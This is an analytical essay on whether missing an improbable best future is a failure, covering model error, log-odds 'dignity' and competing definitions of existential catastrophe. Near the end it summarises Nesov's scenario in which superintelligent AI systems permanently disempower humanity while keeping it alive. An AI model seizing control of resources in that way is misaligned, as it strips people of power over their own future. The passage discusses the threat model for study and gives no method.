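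But people can sometimes acquire the narrow ability. Procrastinate could give a friend $1,000 and ask her to donate it to a cause he detests if he misses the deadline. Constitutions, treaties and endowments can do something similar for groups by making it harder for later people to stop. A path that isn't live as a whole may have a live first step, which is to make the later steps more likely.

It also matters who makes the prediction. Southwood notes a difference between an editor avoiding sending work to Procrastinate because he won't finish it and Procrastinate declining it for that reason, even if he is right. "It isn't going to happen" is a forecast when the editor says it, but it sounds like an excuse coming from Procrastinate. If the joint effort needs an objector's own help, that objector is to some extent in Procrastinate's position.

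Finally, people can close a path that was once open. In an example by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong that Brennan and Southwood discuss, Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to see a film at a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place. Brennan and Southwood say that by 5.45 Adams no longer ought to meet Brown at six, because he can't. But he may properly feel guilty, and he owes Brown an apology. If he had broken his leg on the way instead, he would have been equally unable to get there, but nobody would blame him. So if people in 2100 find that the wonderful future is no longer attainable, they can't conclude that nobody failed without finding out whether the path was closed by an accident or by someone's choice.

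### Whose failure would it be?

Procrastinate controls both whether he accepts and whether he writes, but nobody has that kind of control over the long-term future. Suppose the joint effort needs twenty governments, and each has an independent 0.8 chance of doing its part. The chance that all twenty do is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, close to the 0.01 in the neglected effort. Success is very unlikely even though each government is likely to cooperate. On average, four will refuse, which is enough to waste the work of the other sixteen.

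If one government decided to cooperate for certain, the chance of a joint effort would rise only to 0.8¹⁹, or about 0.014. With a 0.1 chance of success and 990 at stake, that increase is worth about 0.29. If all twenty did the same, the expected gain would be about 98, whereas twenty separate gains of 0.29 add up to less than 6. Each government could truthfully say that its own decision would have made little difference, even though together they would have given up a great deal. Adding up what each did wrong would therefore miss most of the loss.

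This doesn't make everyone guilty. Michael Stocker imagined a man who ought to pick up broken glass from a path that barefoot children use, but some of the children lasso him and tie him to a tree. Brennan and Southwood argue that the man would owe no apology if a boy then cut his foot, and that this shows his obligation had lapsed. The sixteen governments that did their part also owe no apology for the effort's collapse. "Humanity failed" may be true of the twenty together, but it is unfair if it suggests that all of them behaved badly.

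The word "we" can hide this. Brennan and Southwood warn that people often say "we ought to" when they mean that someone else ought to, such as the managers of a company. They insist that the group that ought to act must be the group that can. When only the twenty governments acting together could have made the effort, we can't criticise a voter in one of those countries for not making it, though we may criticise the voter for not supporting it.

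What humanity as a whole can do is even less clear, because humanity isn't organised as an agent. On the conditional account, what an agent can do depends on what would happen if it tried, and a crowd of strangers can't try to do anything in the way a government can. Southwood considers treating all claims about what such groups can do as false or meaningless, or translating them into claims about individuals. He thinks both options have significant drawbacks. Many of the most important questions in politics are about whether a divided collection of people could become a group that acts together. Even if every member can do their part, it doesn't follow that they can work together.

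*Feasibility*, an article on individual and collective action, argues that some collective demands that seem feasible are not. People can easily make this mistake by imagining that everybody tries at once. If every soldier on Earth tried to stop fighting tomorrow, all wars would end, but the hardest part is getting every soldier to try. A live path for a large group has to include the steps by which its members come to act together. For example, twenty governments that are afraid of acting alone could sign a treaty that takes effect only when all of them have joined. If three of them could propose it with a real chance of persuading the others, the path begins with those three, and if they don't bother, they in particular have failed.

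There may be no such starting point. Southwood suggests that democracy might come to a country only through the gradual evolution of its institutions, with no person or group able to bring it about. The wonderful future could be like that. If so, an outcome that missed it would fall short of a benchmark, as a bad harvest does, but the reply would be mistaken because nobody would have had a path to take.

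### What the reply has to add

Anyone answering the objection has to say who could have acted and what they could have done. They also have to claim that those actors could have found this course of action and brought themselves to take it while it was still open, and that taking it would have made the wonderful future much more likely than the forecast suggests. For example, someone might say: "These governments could agree on a plan they already understand. If they did, the best future would have perhaps one chance in ten. We give it one in a thousand mainly because we don't expect them to agree."

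The reply already explains why the good outcome is very unlikely, so an objector can't answer it by repeating that the outcome is unlikely. But the objector can ask where the "one chance in ten" comes from. If nobody has ever made such an effort, there is no record of how often it works, and the estimate may come from the same model that produced the 0.001. If the true chance of success given an effort is nearer one in a thousand, the supposed neglect is only people not trying something that would almost certainly have failed.

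## How much does a low inside-view probability settle?

The person making the reply concedes only a low *inside-view* probability, and people can use a model without fully trusting it. An engineer who calculates in an hour that a bridge has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing would be foolish to bet at those odds before a colleague has checked the sums. A sensible bet would depend on the all-things-considered probability, which allows for mistakes in the model and for any other evidence. So if the inside-view probability of the wonderful future is 0.001, we need to know how far the all-things-considered probability could be from that, and in which direction.

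### Two years or eight?

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school curriculum about judgment and decision-making. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes how he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also thought that their team was slightly below average. The team finished about eight years later.

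The team based its written estimates on the details of its own project, which is the inside view in its original sense, and the expert took the outside view in the second answer. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that the inside view makes people too optimistic because they base predictions on plans and scenarios and neglect how such plans usually turn out.

This is a difficulty for the reply because correcting an inside view of this kind makes success look less likely. But the curriculum team had a hopeful plan, whereas the person making the reply has a model that already predicts failure. Evidence that hopeful planners are too optimistic therefore doesn't show whether forecasters who expect failure are too pessimistic.

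The outside view also needs a suitable set of similar cases, or "reference class". Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's forecast was surely accurate by luck, and that the general argument for the outside view is that it shows roughly where the answer lies when the reference class is well chosen. Other curriculum teams were an obvious choice. But nobody has a list of civilisations that reached or missed a wonderful future, so a forecaster has to use less similar cases, such as past attempts at ambitious social reform.

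Writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites about rationality and the long-term future, came to use both terms more broadly. According to the Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that it would be odd if depression were the one area where the inside view never misled us. He was applying the term to how things seem to a person with depression rather than to project plans.

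Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complains that people use "outside view" for too many methods. His list includes extrapolating a trend, averaging the results of several methods, deferring to a large group of experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. His list for "inside view" includes detailed causal models and deferring to a few trusted people, and one well-known forecast of AI progress appears on both lists. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involve a reference class. His main worry is that people trust the other methods more than they should because reference classes have a good record, so a hunch sounds more scientific when someone calls it the outside view. He recommends that people stop using both terms and name the method they mean.

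One reader replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that this is no reason to give those words up. Another thought that the two lists differ in a useful way, because the outside methods involve looking for patterns and the inside methods involve looking for mechanisms. Kokotajlo's advice is still worth following here, because "my inside view is 0.001" could mean either that a detailed model gives 0.001, with no allowance for mistakes, or that the speaker would believe 0.001 without deferring to anyone else. In the second case, the speaker may already have allowed for mistakes, and if so, a listener who raises the figure to allow for them would be counting them twice. The calculation below assumes the first meaning.

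### The arithmetic of being wrong

Suppose someone has 0.8 trust in a model that gives the best future a probability of 0.001, and thinks that the probability would be 0.05 if the model is wrong. The all-things-considered probability is

P(best future) = P(model right) × P(best future if right) + P(model wrong) × P(best future if wrong)

= (0.8 × 0.001) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.0008 + 0.01 = 0.0108.

This is about eleven times the model's estimate. Nearly 93% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so making the model more precise would hardly help. If the model's estimate were 0.0001, or even zero, the result would still be about 0.01.

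Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an argument yields an extremely small probability, we also have to ask how likely the argument is to be sound. One of their examples was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance of this was minute. But suppose an argument gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and one in a thousand arguments of that quality contains a serious mistake. Then most of the risk may come from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and his colleagues were not claiming that the collider was dangerous.

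"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies it and in the calculation. Checking the sums finds only mistakes in the calculation. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, and it released about 15 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it contributed a great deal.

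In the running example, if the probability of the best future rises to 0.0108 and the probability of ruin falls by the same amount, the average outcome rises from 9 to 18.8, well above the value of the mess. So an objector who says the mess is no worse than the average outcome needs to be very confident in the model.

However, a higher probability doesn't always support the reply. The model might be wrong because the wonderful future would arrive whatever anyone did. That would make the future more likely, but it wouldn't give people an opportunity they could neglect. Model error supports the reply only if the model may have underestimated what people could achieve by acting.

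The correction can also lower a probability. The corrected figure lies between the model's estimate and the probability of the good outcome if the model is wrong, so the correction raises the estimate only if that second probability is higher.

| Model's probability | Trust in the model | Probability if the model is wrong | All-things-considered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0108 |
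| 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.1505 |

The fourth row might describe someone who got 0.001 by multiplying the probabilities of three steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, and now suspects they overlooked a fourth step just as hard. Kahneman's team made this sort of mistake when their plans left out most of what would delay them.

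With 0.8 trust in the model, correcting for the chance that it is wrong can lower an estimate of 0.001 by at most a fifth, but could in principle raise it two hundredfold. So admitting that a very low estimate may be wrong often raises it, and the size of the increase depends almost entirely on how probable the outcome is if the model is wrong.

### Who says it would be 0.05?

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to people supplying such numbers without an argument. He is a critic of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important things people can do. In a December 2025 blog post, he describes a move he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". It begins when someone says that a bold claim about the future is implausible and has little evidence behind it. The claim's defender offers no new evidence, but says that the claim must have at least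 a 1% chance of being true, and that 1% is enough because so much is at stake.

Thorstad challenges the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will soon fall. On the versions behind the largest estimates of the future's value, the risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or even a billion years. He doesn't think it obvious that these claims together have a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

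He adds that anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would happily give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most such claims must be very improbable, because they exclude one another and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. By the same reasoning, if the model is wrong, at most twenty incompatible futures could each have a probability of 0.05. Someone who gives the wonderful future that probability should be able to say why it is more likely than most of the alternatives.

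Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad uses as an example, replied that Thorstad had misread him. He says he was describing a mistake he calls the "best model fallacy", which is to calculate expected value using only the model most likely to be true, and that he wasn't arguing for any particular probability. Suppose we have 99% confidence in a model on which a project is worth 1, and 1% in a rival on which it is worth 1,000,000. The expected value is about 10,000, although the project is almost certainly worth 1. Chappell accepts that other high-stakes possibilities might cancel out this large value. He also denies that sceptics can treat their own starting probabilities as the default, because reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with.

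Chappell is right about the form of the calculation, and an objector who reasons "my best model says it won't happen, so there was nothing to miss" commits the fallacy he describes. But averaging over models doesn't help if we have no good reason for the weights. A participant in the discussion of Thorstad's post gave the example of the law of gravity, in which the force falls with the square of the distance, so the exponent is −2. Suppose we ask some seven-year-olds to pick the exponent from three options, and 60% choose −2, 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200. The weighted average is −45.2, which is absurd.

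A specific rival model would help. If the figure of 0.001 comes from three one-in-ten steps, someone might argue that whatever achieved the first step, such as an unusually capable international institution, would also make the later steps much easier. If each later step then had a 0.7 chance, the total would be 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049, or about 0.05. Critics could then ask for evidence that success at one step makes success at the next more likely, and ask why anyone should give this model 0.2 of their confidence.

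A reference class might also support the number. Forecasters would ask how often people have succeeded at undertakings that looked nearly hopeless when they began. They would have to count forgotten failures as well as famous successes such as the abolition of the slave trade, just as Kahneman's expert counted the teams that gave up. They could also check how often events happen when models of this kind give them a probability of 0.001. If such events happen about once in a hundred times, a corrected figure near 0.01 would be reasonable. But this check would take thousands of forecasts, and forecasts about the next few centuries can't be scored yet.

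People want the wonderful future, unlike the time of carols. Another participant in the same discussion made this point about the time of perils, arguing that people generally want to avoid disasters and so are likely to aim for a world with less risk, whereas hardly anyone will ever aim for compulsory carols. This is a reason not to treat the wonderful future as just another invented scenario, but it isn't enough by itself to justify a probability of 0.05. It also supports the *best* future less than an adequate one, because people who want good lives for their descendants may stop well short of the best.

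### Can a tiny probability count as zero?

Some philosophers and mathematicians have proposed ignoring probabilities below a certain threshold. Thorstad mentions thresholds of around 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. An objector who adopted one of these thresholds could say that missing a good outcome isn't a failure at all if its probability was below the threshold.

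The argument for a threshold is that without one, almost any omission could be a massive failure. Suppose a stranger tells you that posting a blank letter would raise the chance of 10⁴⁰ happy lives by 10⁻³⁰. If you believe the numbers and don't post the letter, you have given up 10¹⁰ happy lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people alive today. Yet nobody would call this one of the worst failures in history. A threshold explains why, though another possible explanation is that the stranger's numbers are worthless.

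The argument against ignoring probabilities below a threshold is that the result depends on how we divide up the actions. Suppose a million people could each raise the chance of the best future by one in ten million. Each contribution is below both Condorcet's threshold and Borel's, so each person may ignore it. But together they would raise the chance by 0.1, and no one thinks a one-in-ten chance is negligible. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill also point out that people sensibly wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, even though the risk of dying is only about one in a million.

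A threshold therefore makes most sense when applied to what people could have achieved together. At that level, 0.001 is a hundred times Condorcet's threshold, the highest of the three, so the objector would need a much higher threshold than any of these. Thorstad has a better argument about smaller probabilities. If a path to the good future depends on many doubtful claims, multiplying their probabilities may give a result below even Monton's threshold. That is a reason to ask for evidence for each claim, but it doesn't count against an estimate of 0.001 that already takes them all into account.

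### Yudkowsky's "dignity"

If a good outcome is unlikely whatever people do, it is hard to tell whether their work is helping. In a LessWrong post on 1 April 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure progress in this situation. He thought humanity was very unlikely to survive the development of advanced AI, and suggested that people aim to raise the log-odds of survival. He called gains on this scale "dignity".

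If an outcome has probability *p*, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and doubling the odds adds one bit. The log-odds scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one, so it shows changes that are too small to notice on an ordinary scale. Howes (2021) had already applied this scale to the risk of extinction in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*. The last column below uses the difference of 990 between the best future and the mess.

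| Change in probability | Change in odds | Gain in log-odds | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 1:999 to 1:499 | About 1 bit | 0.99 |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 1:1 to about 2:1 | About 1 bit | About 168 |
| 0.99 to 0.995 | 99:1 to 199:1 | About 1 bit | About 5 |

Supporters of the proposal thought log-odds would help people who disagree about the overall probability. One of them imagined picking a combination lock without knowing how many dials it has. Learning one digit provides about 3.3 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree on how much progress they have made, even if they disagree about whether they will open the lock.

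The most technical objection was that maximising log-odds leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose one option gives a fixed 0.5% chance of survival, and another uses a coin toss to decide whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%. The coin toss is better, because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But averaging the log-odds of its two results gives it the same score as a fixed chance of about 0.32%, so the rule ranks it lower. A person who followed the rule might refuse to learn useful facts, since learning how the coin landed would lower their score on average.

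Yudkowsky answered that people should aim for the highest probability of success in the long run, and use log-odds only as a short-run guide while the probability is still very low. He compared this to gambling, where someone who expects many more chances to bet shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, because a loss would leave them nothing to bet with. This is a reasonable defence of log-odds as a rule of thumb, but on this view log-odds no longer measure what is ultimately worth having.

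A second commenter noticed that the log-odds scale hides how much model error matters. Suppose an action would add one bit whether or not the model is right. If the model is right, the probability goes from 0.001 to about 0.002. If it is wrong, the probability goes from 0.05 to about 0.095. If we are 80% confident in the model, about 92% of the expected benefit comes from the case where it is wrong. We should therefore strongly prefer this action to one that adds a bit only if the model is right. But the two look equally good in log-odds when the model is right, and the scale doesn't show how much more a bit raises the probability when the model is wrong.

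Other readers objected to the word "dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply post, accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but finds the phrase depressing and doubts it would help anyone do so. In card games, a player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and a losing player does best to plan for drawing one of them. Some commenters would have preferred to talk about heroism, while others said the bleak original post had moved them to start working on the problem. These reports describe what motivates particular people, and they may all be accurate.

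One commenter doubted that continuing to work on something truly futile is dignified, and thought people might do better to enjoy the time they have left. A defender of the proposal agreed for the case where the chance of success is absurdly small, but thought one in a hundred was far too high for humanity to give up on its future.

In the dispute about failure, log-odds are more useful for judging effort than for measuring loss. People who raise the probability of the best future from 0.001 to 0.002 and then get the mess may have done all that anyone could. But as the table's last column shows, neglecting to gain one bit of log-odds loses far more expected value at 0.50 than at 0.001, so it can be a far larger failure there.

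## Is a future far below the best possible one a catastrophe?

Philosophers who study existential risk wanted a term for every event that would ruin humanity's long-term prospects, including events that leave people alive. They therefore had to decide whether missing the wonderful future and getting the mess instead belongs in the same category as extinction. They disagree on much the same point as the objector and the person making the claim. Some measure the loss against the best future humanity could have reached, and others against the future it had reason to expect.

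### Lost potential and lost expected value

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential catastrophe, includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's later definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, covers both.

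Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, explain why extinction alone is too narrow a definition of existential catastrophe. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and prevents all rebellion for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Although the eruption kills people, the regime did most of the damage when it took power. They also note that Bostrom's definition compares our future with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to achieve something extremely good counts as a catastrophe. This is very nearly the claim that missing a very unlikely good outcome is a massive failure, but it includes no condition on how likely the outcome was.

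One could object to this reading because destroying a potential is different from leaving it unused. If people could settle other planets in any century but never do, it is hard to name an event that destroyed their potential.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves object that potential isn't all or nothing. Suppose the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If its takeover doesn't count as a catastrophe, the definition omits just the sort of event we most want to prevent. If it does count, and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent after all. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value.

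If the future has an expected value of 100 before the takeover, and people afterwards have a 1% chance of recovering all of it, the takeover lowers the expected value from 100 to 1. If the regime later ends any chance of recovery, the expected value falls to 0. Both events are catastrophes on the new definition, since each removes all or nearly all of the remaining expected value. If people escape instead, the expected value returns to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and suggest that the origin of life was probably one.

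### Losing one chance in a thousand

Suppose that, in the running example, some event rules out the best future but leaves the relative odds of the mess and ruin unchanged. Once we rescale the remaining probabilities, the expected value falls by about 11%, from 9 to about 8.01. The value of the best attainable future falls by 99%, from 1,000 to 10.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the competing definitions and suggests 90% as the threshold for a "large fraction", though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She measures losses against immediate, painless human extinction. If ruin is about as bad as that, a loss of 11% is far below both thresholds. The same event is therefore an existential catastrophe when judged by the best attainable outcome, but a modest setback when judged by expected value.

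That changes if the best future is better than we supposed.

| Value of the best future | Expected value before | Expected value after | Fall in expected value | Fall in best attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 8.01 | 11% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 18 | 8.01 | 56% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 108 | 8.01 | 93% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,008 | 8.01 | 99% | 99.999% |

The loss of expected value passes 50% when the best future is worth about 8,000, or about 800 times as much as the mess, and 90% when it is worth about 72,000, or about 7,200 times as much. So even someone who compares outcomes only with what there was reason to expect can be right to call the failure "massive", but not if the best future is only a hundred times better than the mess.

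The probability matters as well. Allowing for model error raised it from 0.001 to 0.0108 in the earlier calculation. At the higher probability, closing the path lowers the expected value by 57%, from 18.8 to about 8.1, even if the best future is worth only 1,000. Two people who both expect the mess could therefore disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened if only one of them trusts the model.

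Greaves reaches a result that sounds like the objector's. If it is almost certain that some very good thing will not happen, then getting it would be a eucatastrophe, but missing it is no catastrophe, because missing it is close to being the status quo. The first row of the table fits this. The last row doesn't, although the best future is equally unlikely there. The fall in expected value is

*p* × (value of the best future − average value of the other outcomes),

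and a tiny *p* doesn't make the product small if the difference in brackets is big enough. Greaves's remark holds only where the good thing is more improbable than it is valuable, so to speak, and the objector would have to show that the wonderful future is like that.

### Can "potential" ignore probability?

Greaves gives two arguments against defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future that remains possible. First, perhaps no future ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could put every atom back in its place. Humanity's potential would then never fall. Second, a dictatorship could take power that would almost certainly last until humanity died out, but had a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future would be as good as before, so potential in this sense wouldn't have dropped much, yet this takeover is exactly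 what people who worry about existential catastrophe want to avoid.

The second argument is more damaging to a definition that ignores probability. If an event cuts the chance of the best future from 0.001 to 0.00001, humanity loses none of its potential under this definition, because the best possible future is still worth 1,000. If a later event removes the remaining 0.00001 chance, humanity loses 99% of its potential, although the probabilities have hardly changed. Someone who calls the missing 990 a massive loss without mentioning probability relies on this same measure.

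Greaves argues in a footnote that the natural fix, counting only live possibilities, leads back to expected value, because the line between live and bare possibilities must depend on how probable they are. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value, though she doesn't claim that her argument is conclusive.

This poses a difficulty for the reply to the objector, which relies on a path being live. But whether a path is live depends on the chance of success *if people take it*, and Greaves's footnote overlooks the difference between that and the chance that they will reach the good outcome. She does discuss a definition based on the first chance, which Ord had considered and which equates humanity's potential with its expected value given that it follows the best possible course of action.

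The two earlier cases show the difference this makes. In the neglected effort, people have a 0.01 chance of trying and, if they try, a 0.1 chance of success. In the long shot, they are certain to try and have a 0.001 chance of success. Suppose that in each case an event makes success impossible, so people are certain to get the mess, worth 10.

| | Neglected effort | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value before the path closes | 10.99 | 10.99 |
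| Fall when it closes | 9% | 9% |
| Expected value before, given the best course of action | 109 | 10.99 |
| Fall when it closes | 91% | 9% |

The two cases are identical if potential is measured by plain expected value, and neither is a catastrophe. If potential instead depends on the best course of action, closing off the path is an existential catastrophe in the neglected effort, even at the stricter threshold, but still a small loss in the long shot. Anyone who makes the reply should prefer this second definition.

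Greaves rejects the assumption that humanity follows its best course, because many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes only because humanity doesn't act well in them. If a dictator takes permanent control, humanity's best course includes the dictator giving up power, so the assumption rules out a permanent dictatorship. She is right if "humanity" includes the dictator. But we could ask instead what everyone outside the regime could achieve. Once the regime is secure, their best course is worth very little, so the takeover is a catastrophe for them. This makes potential relative to a group. Anyone who uses the idea has to say whose potential they mean, and the reply was incomplete without that anyway.

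### Bad news, non-events and drift

An event can reveal damage without causing it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used advanced AI to make itself permanent, while most people still hope to overthrow it. When they discover the truth, the future they can expect gets much worse, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the regime took over. Greaves reaches this answer by asking what an event would change if it occurred, holding fixed whatever it doesn't cause. She calls this method counterfactual imaging, and it differs from asking how we should revise our expectations on learning that the event has occurred.

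The rescaling in the example follows the second method, but the choice hardly matters here. If the lost 0.001 all goes to the mess, the expected value is 8.01, and if it all goes to ruin, it is 8.00. The choice matters more when people learn that a path never existed. If physicists proved that the best future had always been impossible, someone who had believed in a best future worth 1,000,000 would have to lower their expectations by 99%. That would be terrible news, but it would not be a catastrophe or anyone's failure.

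Calling a missed good outcome a massive failure requires either an event that ruled the outcome out or someone who could have pursued it and didn't. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that we think more naturally about events than about non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it could have, they find it clearer to speak of a eucatastrophe that didn't happen than of a catastrophe that lasted billions of years. Greaves similarly suggests that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one isn't, though some other event might make a settlement much less likely.

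People could still lose most of the future's expected value without any dramatic event. Suppose the best future is worth 1,000,000 and neglect reduces its probability by a tenth in each of fifty decades. Each decade's loss is less than 10% of the expected value at its start, far below either threshold. After fifty decades, the expected value is about 13 instead of 1,008, a loss of almost 99%. The shrinking fish stocks that Daniel Pauly described followed the same pattern.

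Another definition in Greaves's survey covers this case. Under it, an existential catastrophe has occurred between two dates if the expected value, calculated from the objective chances at each date, has dropped by a large enough fraction. Greaves prefers to use the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, because it is unclear which theory should supply the objective ones. That is a fair reason, but comparing objective chances at two dates seems to work better for losses that nobody notices as they happen.

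### How narrow is the target?

All of this matters much more if most futures in which humanity survives fall well short of the best, as William MacAskill argues they do in *Better Futures*, an essay series published by Forethought. The figures mentioned earlier were an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future 10% as good as the best feasible one. With those figures, removing all risk to survival would gain 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would gain 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill doesn't conclude that people should stop working on survival, because improving the futures in which we survive may be much harder.

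He and Fin Moorhouse define the best feasible future as the one humanity would get if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of what we think could happen. A near-best future has at least 90% of its value and a mostly-great one at least 50%. The percentile sets the kind of limit that Nagel left open. It includes a future with a probability of 0.001 but excludes a still better one with a probability of one in a million, so missing the second doesn't count as a shortfall. The exact figure is a matter of convenience, but it means that even these demanding standards don't compare our future with one in which we find Aladdin's lamp.

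Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with history. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid ranks, and often nobody at the time found it obvious that these were wrong. They think the present also contains a moral catastrophe, and point to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year. By "moral catastrophe" they mean a large enough loss of value, whether or not many people are responsible for it. The person who calls the mess a massive failure uses "failure" in much the same way.

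They then argue that one serious flaw could cost a future most of its value even if it were rich, free and peaceful, and even if its inhabitants were content. For example:

- People might own digital minds as they own software now, and treat them far worse than they could.
- Whoever reaches other star systems first might keep them.
- A civilisation might fill itself with blissful "happiness machines", which would be a triumph if only pleasant experience matters and close to worthless if friendship, knowledge and autonomy matter too.

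If the value of a future is the product of several such factors, a society can do fairly well on all of them and still fall far short of the best possible future. A society that scored 80% on each of ten factors would achieve 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore conclude that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and that society would probably have to aim for that range deliberately. In another essay, they doubt that enough people will aim for it.

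The result is so low partly because multiplying the factors assumes that each is indispensable, so 80% on one does nothing to make up for 80% on another. The examples also conflict, since the happiness machines are a disaster on one theory of wellbeing and ideal on another. They show only that nearly every future is poor according to *some* moral view, which may not be the correct one. A weaker form of the argument survives, because whichever view is correct, a society that confidently builds its future around a different one could lose most of what was possible.

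Moorhouse and MacAskill take the opposing views seriously. The most appealing is what they call "easygoing liberalism", on which abundance and personal freedom are enough for a mostly-great future. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They admit that it isn't intuitively obvious that such a future falls far short. To say that it does is to say that we should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction in preference to a guarantee of it. (Hoping for a gamble is not the same as being entitled to take it on everyone's behalf.)

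A ceiling on value could also make good futures easy to reach. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought article, describes theories on which value rises with total wellbeing but never exceeds some maximum. If the maximum is low, a common-sense utopia is already close to it. The article supports a low maximum with the intuition that it isn't worth giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of some other future, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

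People who say that the best future is worth 1,000,000 should think that gamble a hundred times better than a guaranteed future worth 10, because a 0.1% chance of 1,000,000 is worth 1,000. If the best future is worth only 1,000, the gamble is worth 1 and the guarantee is better. Readers who would refuse the gamble have some reason to use the first row of the earlier table, where losing the chance meant an 11% loss.

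*Beyond Existential Risk* still finds the case for a ceiling inadequate, as well as Bostrom's suggestion that any sufficiently good civilisation would drift towards the best one. An immortal dictator, for instance, might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. The paper also notes that Bostrom thought his concept most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. To show the problem in other cases, it gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make every later century 5% worse. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 100, the government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95. The 5% decline is therefore worse than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe, even though nobody would call the decline itself an existential catastrophe.

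### Alive, comfortable and left with very little

Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future that tests these definitions. Nesov argues that superintelligent AI systems would have no use for human beings, and so no reason to exploit them as people exploit farm animals. Keeping humanity alive and well would take almost none of these systems' resources, so even a slight regard for human welfare, perhaps absorbed from human writing during training, might be enough. Slight regard wouldn't be enough for them to give humanity a large share of the reachable universe, because that would take far more resources. People could live well, but they could never grow to match the most powerful minds, and in the extremely distant future their smaller share of resources would run out sooner.

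One reply under the post, apparently Nesov's own, gives a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant share of the universe and a 20% chance of extinction. On those figures, the probability of existential catastrophe is 98% if missing that share counts as one, and 20% if only extinction does. Two people who agree on every forecast could therefore report probabilities 78 percentage points apart because they define the term differently.

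The comments under the post are mostly about whether the forecast is right. One commenter thinks it depends on a fragile balance, because slightly less regard for humanity would lead to extinction and slightly more would lead to real power-sharing. Another borrows an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky. If machines surrounded the Sun to collect its energy, the light Earth needs would be as small a share of their supply as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, but billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who would like the money.

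Other disputes are about terminology. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* criticizes Bostrom's concept for conflating extinction with losing control of most of the universe. *Levels of Doom* points out that people also use "doom" for either outcome, and that many who already feel both powerless and content see little difference between disempowerment and the best future. *Varieties of Doom* puts the loss of a glorious, deathless future under its own heading.

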